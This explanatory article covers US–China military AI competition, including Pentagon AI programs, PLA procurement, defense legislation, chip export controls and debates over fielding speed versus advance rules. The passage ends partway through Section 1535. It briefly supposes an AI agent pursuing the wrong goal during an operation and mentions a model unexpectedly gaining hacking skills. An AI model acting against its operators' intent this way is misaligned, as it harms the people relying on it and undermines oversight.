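# US–China military AI competition and reactive US policy

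## How a rival's progress in military AI becomes US policy

The United States and China are both bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces, and officials in each country study the other for signs of an advantage. In Washington, intelligence agencies, congressional committees and the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) assess these signs before the government responds with a law, a budget line or an order. Some of these bodies can act within weeks, while others need more than a year. AI companies release new models many times a year.

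### What military AI covers

Military AI means AI that armed forces use for intelligence, planning, targeting, cyber operations, logistics or autonomous weapons. Much of it sorts information for human staff, and only some of it steers weapons.

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor and intelligence data on one screen and helps staff find targets and assign forces to them. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to relieve analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran. That figure comes from the office that runs the system, and it does not show how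 many of the strikes hit what they should have.

The Pentagon also gives its staff frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It opened the GenAI.mil platform in December 2025, starting with Google's Gemini, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). By May 2026, Stanley counted over 1.2 million users.

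Among China's military AI projects, drone swarms get the most publicity. In March 2026 state television showed the Atlas system, in which a combat vehicle launches a swarm, backed by a command vehicle and a support vehicle. It is harder to tell how advanced such swarms are. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper Global Times, summarizes an assessment by a research institute of CETC, a large state electronics company. The institute called swarms of identical drones mature and said they could regroup after losses or jamming. It said mixed swarms that work together across air, land and sea were still a problem, and it complained of duplicated projects and hype. These admissions are more believable than the claims of success, which a state firm has an incentive to advertise.

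Swarms are one part of a broader modernization of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The PLA describes this as moving from mechanization to "informatization", meaning networks and data, and then to "intelligentization", the use of AI and other new technologies to decide faster and strike more precisely. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests to vendors that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The requests are much weaker evidence of the PLA's current capabilities than of what it wants.

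Many of the vendors are civilian. Under a strategy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government tries to draw private firms and universities into defense work. In 1978, Deng Xiaoping had instead encouraged defense firms to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present strategy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defense policy. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied 2,857 AI contract awards from the same two years. Of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership. Yet state-owned companies and defense-linked institutes were eleven of the top fifteen suppliers, and McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the strategy had brought in the newcomers.

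### Two kinds of gap

When American officials speak of "the gap" with China, they may mean a capability gap or a fielding gap. The capability gap is the measured or perceived difference between what the two countries' AI systems can do. The fielding gap is the difference in how far their armed forces have put AI into use, regardless of how good the models are. A country can lead in one and trail in the other. In 2026 The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, cited estimates that Chinese open models were three to seven months behind the best American ones. It added that such a short lead matters little militarily because armed forces take years to absorb a new technology.

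Each country also has a policy lag, the time between a capability becoming available and rules, tests and doctrine for it taking effect. For example, in the annual defense law passed in December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to finish assessing its major AI systems by January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). GenAI.mil opened in the same month that the law passed, so it could run for two years before that assessment is due, although other tests may well come sooner.

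Reactive policy responds to a surprise or a rival's perceived gain without earlier preparation, while anticipatory policy consists of rules, tests or plans that officials set before the capability or event they are meant for. The December 2025 law contains both. It banned the Pentagon from using products of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models caught Washington off guard early that year. It also created a steering committee of senior officials who must send Congress a policy by January 31, 2027 for far more advanced AI, including systems that might match people across most tasks. The committee's influence is unclear because Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own.

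### Who acts, and how fast

Intelligence assessments mostly come out once a year. The director of national intelligence presents a threat assessment to the Senate each spring, and Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, called China "the most capable competitor" in AI. The Pentagon sends Congress a separate report on China's military, which Congress has required for twenty-five years, according to the preface in Small Wars Journal's *Report to Congress on Military and Security Developments* (2025). In the December 2025 edition, Pentagon officials wrote that Chinese progress on language models had "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading US models. That progress dated from 2024, so Congress read about it a year or more later.

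Hearings have no fixed calendar and no legal force, but officials use them to connect a threat to a request. Stanley told the subcommittee that, according to experts he did not name, the Chinese state had put an estimated $150–300 billion into energy for AI and into compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. He compared this with tens of billions in coordinated US federal investment, then described the computing centers the Pentagon plans to build.

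Binding instructions usually come in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. Congress treats few other bills as certain to pass, so members add provisions to it that might fail on their own. The fiscal 2026 version had nearly two dozen on AI. The House Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the next bill on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The full House passed the bill in July by 216 votes to 212, as Williams reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. On this schedule, a response to a concern that arises in the autumn has to be added during the closing negotiations or wait for the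 next bill.

The NDAA authorizes spending, but separate appropriations bills provide the money. Three of the four House and Senate committees that work on the defense budget had finished their drafts by August, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's defense bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a committee draft on November 15, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund. When these bills run late, Congress normally passes stopgap funding, which keeps existing programs going and generally bars new ones.

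A president can move faster than Congress. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. He also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. The House's summer draft of the NDAA would have allowed a year for the weapons policy, but it specified the policy's required contents in more detail.

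Directive 3000.09, a policy the Pentagon wrote for itself, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before forces use it. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement for an urgent military need. Congress has not put the directive into law, so the Pentagon can change it alone but must brief the defense committees within 30 days.

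Contracts are the quickest. Stanley testified that his office had cut the time for one flexible type of agreement from years to as little as 45 days. At that speed, the Pentagon could sign about a dozen such agreements, one after another, in the eighteen months Congress allowed for the assessment framework.

### From a signal to a decision and back

The path from a Chinese advance to an American decision has five steps, and the last feeds the first. A signal about China appears. Someone assesses what it means, and the assessment becomes a public alarm. Washington decides something, and then Beijing reads that decision and draws its own conclusions. The treatment of Chinese open-weight models in 2026 shows the steps at work. (An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can run it.)

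Signals of a rival's progress are usually fragments, such as a contract notice, a parade or a test score. One came in July 2026, when Baptista reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to help build military AI. Assessment had already begun in April, when two House committees opened a joint investigation of Chinese models in the American economy. Over seven months, they collected company documents and heard classified briefings.

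In the foreword to a joint report published in November (House Homeland Security Committee et al., 2026), the chairmen compared Chinese AI to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and years later Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. "The response came far too late," the chairmen wrote. They used the comparison to argue for acting early, and chose examples that supported their argument. The report also drew on Chinese procurement records. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills* (2026), these indicated that the PLA had sought servers able to run DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models for a command system. A purchase request is evidence that the PLA intended to use the models, but does not establish that it did.

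In October, before the report came out, the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The chairmen now want restrictions that also cover federal contract work and critical infrastructure. Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote both procurement studies, described the appeal of such bans to the Wall Street Journal, saying there is "a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy", as quoted by CSET, his research center at Georgetown University.

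The hardest step to observe is how leaders in Beijing interpret such decisions, and outsiders mostly infer it from behavior. After the US Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, Chinese authorities quietly steered the companies toward domestic suppliers, The Cipher Brief reported. The PLA's requests to vendors also respond to American strengths. Probasco and colleagues found numerous requests for technology to detect US ships and submarines, and others for ways to counter US space systems. They advised Washington to invest in deception and counter-sensing, and to treat the PLA's fast purchasing as one more reason to reform its own procurement.

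Political scientists call this pattern a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and prompt a response. John Herz named it in 1950, and Robert Jervis later argued that it is worst when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes them hard to tell apart. Software that finds submarines can protect a coast or prepare an attack, and a rival cannot count it by satellite as it can count ships. This uncertainty leads both sides to assume the worst. At the Zhuhai air show in December 2026, where some of the Chinese drones on display were still prototypes, a foreign defense executive said that "at a certain point military rivals have to assume it's real, and dangerous" (AsiaOne, *China displays swarm and strike drones at air show*, 2026). Talks can ease such fears, and according to the US treasury secretary, Trump and Xi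 agreed in November that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The security dilemma explains competition only between states that mainly want to be safe. If one state wants to change borders by force, the other's alarm may be justified. Gabbard told the Senate that China is working toward the ability to seize Taiwan by force if necessary, but would probably prefer to avoid a conflict. Americans who accept both points still disagree about which should guide policy.

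Different readings of this loop lead to three positions on US policy. The first is that the United States should stay ahead by fielding AI faster and restricting China's access to the means of catching up. The second is that Congress and the Pentagon should set rules and tests before the next surprise. The third is that the story of a race is itself the danger, because it can be used to justify almost any haste. Their supporters disagree on five questions: how large the gap is and how well anyone can know it; whether alarms about China have driven US decisions; how far US rules lag behind the systems in use; whether haste under a perceived gap raises the risk of disaster; and whether the two countries can agree on limits while they compete.

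## The case for staying ahead by fielding faster and restricting China

Supporters of the first position, who include Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's technology officials, many members of the armed services committees and some outside analysts, think the main danger is falling behind. If one side's forces can find targets, plan and resupply much faster than the other's, they could win before the slower side adapts. Better models alone do not protect the United States, because a rival with slightly worse ones could put them to use sooner. "We absolutely have to stay ahead," Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee on April 30, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026).

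Advocates of staying ahead of China propose to put AI into American military use faster and to keep advanced chips and models out of Chinese hands. They mostly agree on faster military use but disagree about how much to restrict China's access. The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened chip controls.

### The January 2026 strategy memo

The fullest official statement of the case is a six-page strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), which Hegseth signed on January 9. He tells senior leaders to build an "AI-first" force and calls military AI a race. He also says the United States already leads in the military use of AI, so the aim is to extend that lead.

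Seven "pace-setting projects" are meant to show the way. Each has a single accountable leader and reports progress every month. Three concern fighting:

- Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps, for everything from campaign planning to the final steps of a strike.
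- Ender's Foundry builds simulations.

Of the two intelligence projects, Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", while Project Grant has the vaguer task of making deterrence more dynamic. The last two projects, one of which is GenAI.mil, give AI models and agents to the Pentagon's three million staff.

Most of the other orders came with a deadline.

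| Deadline | Order |
|---|---|
| 30 days (February 8) | Every service, command and agency names at least three projects that will follow the first seven |
| 30 days (February 8) | The services and other components hand over catalogs of their data |
| 60 days (March 10) | Every component submits a plan for hiring AI specialists |
| 90 days (April 9) | The chief digital and AI office sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models |
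| 180 days (July 8) | New AI contracts allow "any lawful use" of the product, the kind of term at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic |
| Six months (July 9) | Each of the seven projects gives its first demonstration |
| 30 days after a model's public release | Vendors and the AI office can have the new model in military use |

The last order is the most demanding because it has no end date. Hegseth made it a primary criterion for buying models, so a vendor that cannot keep up should lose business.

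He also targeted the Pentagon's own procedures. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. His list of possible blockers includes contracting, hiring and security approvals, but also testing and certification. An office that refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. Future funding depends mainly on measures of a system's use and its effect on the mission. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

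Hegseth writes in the memo's most disputed sentence that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment is the degree to which a system does what its developers and users intend. Hegseth does not define the word, which could cover anything from a chatbot's slanted answer to an agent that pursues the wrong goal during an operation. The unclassified text gives no estimate of either risk. Hegseth tells officials to treat such tradeoffs "as if we were at war". In a war, each week of delay can lead to deaths, so commanders accept equipment with known faults. Whether peacetime competition with China resembles war in this respect depends on how much harm a slow start would do, which the argument about adoption is meant to show.

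### Why speed of adoption might decide

The argument starts from how quickly good models spread. By the estimates cited above, Chinese open models trail the best American ones by months. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official now at the security company Binary Defense, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage moves to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems. Carlos Perez of TrustedSec, also a security company, cautioned in the same article that Chinese companies also run models they do not release, so the real gap could be smaller or larger. A smaller gap would strengthen the case for speed, while a much larger one would weaken it because the United States would have more time.

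Armed forces, by contrast, change slowly. Project Maven began in 2017, and in May 2026 Stanley was still describing its move to a program of record, the status that gives a system a lasting place in the budget. It took so long, he explained, because the early models helped less than expected. They could pick out objects in drone video, as the engineers had hoped, but analysts still had to switch between eight unconnected screens and slide decks. Things improved once engineers sat with the analysts and rebuilt the tools around how the analysts made decisions. A rival can download a model in an afternoon, but this kind of work takes years. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, believes the Pentagon has used too little AI for a long time.

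If models spread in months and armed forces need years to absorb them, the side that absorbs them faster should come out ahead. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* makes this argument in the most detail. It uses "diffusion" to mean taking a capability from experiment to trusted use across a whole force. It argues that China is organized for diffusion because the leadership can steer universities, laboratories and companies toward military needs. The United States cannot copy that political system, and it has usually had more trouble adopting inventions than making them. On this reading, the seven projects are also meant to clear obstacles such as closed databases and slow security approvals, after which every command has to follow with projects of its own.

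The Cipher Brief exaggerated the contrast when it wrote that China can put its technology companies to work for the military tomorrow, while the United States has to pass a bill first. The Pentagon can sign some contracts in 45 days without a new law, and China's defense industry has its own waste, such as the duplicated swarm projects already mentioned.

Pentagon officials cite the war against Iran as proof that adopting AI works. Stanley testified that the time needed to synchronize targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours, and that the number of users had quadrupled. He said the question was now how to extend the approach to more than three million people, not whether it worked. A Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to write a set of operations orders in about six weeks, a job that usually takes nine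 to twelve months. These time savings are large even if the officials chose their best cases. But a faster order is an advantage only if it is about as good as the slower one. Iran's forces are also far weaker than China's, so the war was an easier test than the conflict the strategy is meant to prepare for.

An early adopter keeps its advantage only if rivals cannot copy its methods as quickly as they copy its models. Hegseth argues in the memo that two decades of military and intelligence operations have given the United States data that no other armed force can reproduce. This is a good argument for tasks such as recognizing vehicles in drone video, but it is less convincing for a war at sea against China, which would look little like the campaigns that produced most of the data.

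The last step in the argument, that a visible lead deters, has the least support. If leaders in Beijing can see that American forces find and strike targets faster than their own, they should be less willing to risk attacking Taiwan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied similar logic to diplomacy in May, saying that China was willing to hold serious talks on AI "because we are in the lead". His remark is one negotiator's guess about the other side's motives, and it concerns talks rather than war. Deterrence also requires Beijing to believe in the lead, and targeting software, unlike a missile, is hard to show off without revealing how it works. The campaign against Iran may have been a convincing demonstration, but there is no public evidence of how Chinese leaders read it.

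### Fast buying and trusted use

Some people who want speed, including Estes, doubt that faster purchasing will deliver it. Estes said that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is "the gap between prototype and trusted operational use", and that most AI programs get stuck there. To reach operational use, a program needs clean data, secure systems to run on, clear authority and people who answer for the results, none of which a quick contract provides.

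By Stanley's own figures, the Pentagon had trained only a little more than 30,000 people to use GenAI.mil by May, or about one for every forty users. Many of the rest may need no training to summarize a document. But the memo ties money partly to usage, and it is much easier to count logins than to find out whether a tool improved a decision. An office that wants to protect its budget therefore has a reason to focus on raising logins, because that is the easiest number to increase.

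Reliance on network connections is another weak point. According to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon could reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, and an enemy would try to cut that link early in a war. In March the Army announced a project to build AI that works with poor communications, but it was still at an early stage. An enemy can also attack data centers directly, as Iran did during the war when it fired drones and missiles at commercial facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

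The Foreign Policy Research Institute, which supports the strategy, names three ways it could fail. Wider data sharing gives spies and hackers more to steal. The 30-day rule for new models could leave the Pentagon dependent on a few companies. And program managers may not obey the orders, because they often have good reasons to keep their data to themselves and repeat other people's security checks. The institute considers this the hardest problem. The Cipher Brief adds that the funding fell short of the memo's goals, although Stanley could point to several billion dollars for unmanned systems in a separate budget law.

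Pentagon officials have answers to most of these concerns. They say that trust comes from use. The memo calls for putting tools in operators' hands, collecting their reactions within days and updating the software quickly, which is how Maven improved. Michael said it would be "irresponsible" to rely on any one partner, and on May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Stanley's office plans portable data centers of up to one megawatt that can run when units lose their network connection. Hegseth told senators that humans, not AI, make lethal decisions. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown's CSET, welcomed the agreements and called access to such systems "long overdue".

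These replies are stronger on access and convenience than on reliability. Users quickly notice when a tool is slow or awkward, but they are much less likely to notice a fault that appears once in ten thousand cases, or only when an enemy is feeding the system false data. Testing is meant to find such faults, but Hegseth listed it among the possible blockers. The institute proposes a compromise called "safe speed", under which a program should accept continuous evaluation and keep auditable records whenever the board waives a requirement. It would also measure how fast a unit can go back to an earlier version when an update goes wrong. The memo attaches no such conditions to waivers, but Congress could impose them by statute, which the board cannot waive.

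### Restricting China's access

The second half of the position aims to slow China down, and the main argument is that compute sold to Chinese civilians is also military compute. *U.S. In ‘Indefinite’ AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reports remarks by Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, at a Hudson Institute event in June. Mast called chips the "keystone" of the American advantage and said that any chip that goes to a Chinese company can end up serving the PLA.

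A Chinese internet company can buy chips and train a general-purpose model, and the PLA can then use the model or rent the chips without appearing on a sales contract. Checking who the buyer is therefore protects very little. Mast acknowledged that he was inferring this, saying "I jump to the conclusion" that the chips go to military use as well. The PLA's requests for servers that can run DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models make the inference reasonable, but they don't show how much of China's compute the PLA uses, which could be a small share.

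The claim is also hard to reconcile with the argument for speed. If a lead of a few months in models means little on the battlefield, it is not obvious why the United States should work so hard to preserve it. The best answer is that running models takes compute, as training them does. An army that wants AI in every headquarters, with thousands of agents working at once, needs many chips even if it gets the model for free. Chip controls could then limit how widely the PLA uses AI, which, on the proponents' own theory, matters more than the quality of any one model.

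Several bills would tighten the controls. Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025 to give Congress oversight of advanced chip sales to adversaries, and Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's version of the defense bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The December version would bar Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips, the generation after Nvidia's H200, to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). A companion bill, the Chip Security Act, is meant to make smuggling harder by tracking exported chips, and another, the MATCH Act, covers the machines that make chips.

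Lawmakers attached all three bills to the NDAA, and on December 8 Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. The government already refuses to let China buy the most advanced chips, so the immediate effect of the Blackwell ban would be to stop the president from trading those chips away in a deal with Beijing. Another Banks bill, the GAIN AI Act, would give American buyers first refusal on chips bound for countries under an arms embargo.

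Not all conservatives like this use of the defense bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) that Congress should leave the chip measures out to avoid harming the American chip industry.

Chip controls do not stop developers from copying models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a strong model's answers to a very large number of questions. The copy acquires part of the original's ability at a fraction of the cost and with fewer chips. In the spring of 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in a memo that entities based mainly in China were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American frontier models. He promised to share information with the companies and look for ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would create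 a legal framework for responding. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that Congress was moving faster than the executive branch on distillation, and that nobody knew whether the White House would support the bill or fight it. Any such law would be hard to apply because companies sell their models' answers and must therefore tell distillers from legitimate customers. A careful distiller can make this harder by spreading its questions over many accounts.

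Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. On November 16 the Commerce Department moved to restrict this with an interim final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau reasons that such compute could train or run models that help develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It decides on applications case by case rather than banning these exports completely.

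The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, as explained in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 scores about 15,800, so around 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than are used in the clusters that train frontier models. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the chips among buildings. Centers that already serve such customers have 90 days from November 19 to get a license. Exporters also need a license to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

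The license requirement for data centers exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products or videos for users, because the bureau does not consider them the same kind of threat. The government therefore accepts that at least some civilian compute can be distinguished from military compute, which is hard to reconcile with Mast's argument.

The rule appeared days after Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, a post he regained later in November. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But Representative Michael Lawler had already introduced a bill on remote access in 2025, and the House had passed it, according to *Trump administration moves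 to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The scandal therefore explains the rule's timing better than its content. It may also help explain why the official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), oddly credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

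### The dispute over the H200

People who want the United States to stay ahead disagree most openly about whether to sell China good chips that are no longer the best. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule limits a chip's shipments to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. It also bars sellers from diverting production from American buyers or supplying military users, and requires Chinese customers to screen remote users. Under an arrangement between Huang and Trump, the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

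Huang argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Supporters of selling chips to China say that the revenue pays for American research, and that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips will find it hard to switch to others. Banks wants a "red line" that would bar the United States from ever sending China any AI chips. He said that in a war, you do not give the enemy your best weapons.

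The two camps disagree over Mast's premise that nobody can separate civilian from military compute. If he is right, the condition against military users is useless, and each H200 sold adds to the PLA's potential. A supporter of the sales has to argue either that screening works or that the H200 is too old to matter much. The December bill settles the question only for Blackwell and leaves the H200 under case-by-case review, which is much less than Banks asked for.

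Beijing's behavior has complicated the arguments of both supporters and critics of the controls. In the spring, Chinese authorities steered companies away from the H200, The Cipher Brief reported, and critics could argue that China no longer needed American chips. By July, Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", though analysts said that self-sufficiency was still the goal, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). That same month, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

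The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company reportedly had American permission to buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its next reported quarter and then stopped shipping them. In November, the company gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026).

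This history is relevant to the most serious objection to restricting China, that the restrictions speed up the growth of its own chip industry. A Chinese company that cannot count on Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier, which then has the customers and income to improve. James thought that the H200 had come too late and that domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market. In July, Beijing condemned the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

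Supporters of the controls reply that China would pursue self-sufficiency anyway. They have good evidence from the spring of 2026, when Beijing held its companies back from buying chips that Washington was willing to sell. This also weakens Huang's argument, because a government that rations imports to protect its own chipmakers will not let its companies become dependent on Nvidia. The July decision supports the controls too, since a government so committed to domestic chips would be unlikely to import an older American one unless its developers were short of compute.

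However, nobody can know what Beijing would have done without American controls, because China's drive for its own chips grew under controls that date back to October 2022. The controls may well be holding back Chinese AI today while building up a future competitor. Mast's answer is to deny China the tools to make advanced chips as well, which is the purpose of the MATCH Act. If that worked, Chinese suppliers would have plenty of customers but could not make enough good chips for them. It would work only if the Dutch and Japanese governments cooperated, because much of the equipment comes from their countries.

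## The case for setting rules before the next surprise

Supporters of the second position also see China as a serious rival. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, wants the Pentagon "to be ambitious in its adoption of AI" while Congress sets the rules. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends keeping American technology out of China's AI development. It also recommends that Washington prepare to steal artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks, if China builds it first. Many hawks would welcome these proposals, but the paper also recommends that the government track when models cross key performance thresholds and open channels with China to talk about AI.

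Unlike Hegseth, these groups argue that a government with no tests, thresholds or plans will react to bad news about China with alarm and act hastily.

### Six steps from policy lag to danger

The argument starts from policy lag and has six steps:

1. A new capability becomes available.
2. The government has no rule, test or plan for it.
3. News breaks that a rival has made a gain.
4. Officials under pressure choose the measure they can take quickest.
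5. To save time, they drop safeguards or improvise them.
6. The rival sees the haste, assumes the worst and hurries too, which leads to the next alarming news.

The first three steps are easy to check against the record. A capability can appear without anyone aiming for it. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes how training AI models as software engineers also gave Anthropic's Mythos advanced hacking skills. The article calls Mythos a "warning shot" and says AI for biological research could bring a similar surprise by helping people design weapons. The alarming news about a rival came in early 2025, with DeepSeek.

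Steps four and five are claims about how officials behave, and the evidence for them is mixed. The DeepSeek ban in the December 2025 defense law also covers models from companies linked to DeepSeek's funder. For other AI companies based in adversary nations, Congress told the secretary only to consider issuing guidance, as Kraus explained in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026). Naming the company behind the last surprise was easier than writing a test that would catch the next one, which fits step four. But the ban came almost a year after the surprise, so it was hardly hasty, and it added a restriction instead of removing one.

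Hegseth's January memo fits step five better, since he listed testing among the possible blockers. But he also wrote that the United States already led in military AI use, and he did not present the memo as a response to any particular Chinese gain. Officials can evidently rush without a surprise, and rules prepared for a surprise may not prevent that.

Because Congress had set few limits on military AI, the Pentagon and Anthropic ended up fighting over improvised safeguards in a purchasing contract. In February 2026, the Pentagon rejected the safeguards Anthropic had proposed, designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI instead, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*.

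Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, give older examples from foreign policy: the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In their account, policymakers could foresee many of the trends behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest outcomes, and then had to scramble. These cases are good evidence that surprises upset strategies. Showing that planning leads to better decisions would also require cases in which a government planned for a shock and then handled it well.

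Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, study such decisions through simulated crises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants face an acute security crisis and work out its implications with a simulated national security adviser. Girven, also at RAND, counts 52 sessions, each using one of nine scenarios, and more than 1,400 player hours, or about thirteen people per two-hour session. These exercises could test the argument directly if only some groups received a plan beforehand, although the players have much less to lose than officials in a real crisis.

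Step six depends on Beijing, whose reasoning outsiders rarely see. Formal models of races show only what would happen if each side reasoned in a certain way.

The argument could fail in at least two ways. First, alarm sometimes produces safeguards. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their governments. Second, a rule set before a surprise may not survive it. Directive 3000.09 can be waived for urgent military needs, and alarmed officials are the most likely to see such a need. This is a reason to prefer statutes to internal policies, because the Pentagon cannot waive a statute unless Congress allows it.

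Preparation could also reduce the alarm, even if some rules did not hold. Officials who follow Chinese models closely should be harder to surprise and can judge sooner whether a new one matters.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress's most direct attempt to prepare is Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA. It resembles a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025 to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Congress, 2025). House and Senate negotiators called it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the compromise they released that December, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. The final law mentions AGI several times without defining it. Kraus points out that an earlier version had defined it by "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence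 across most cognitive tasks".

The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, gives the committee six duties:

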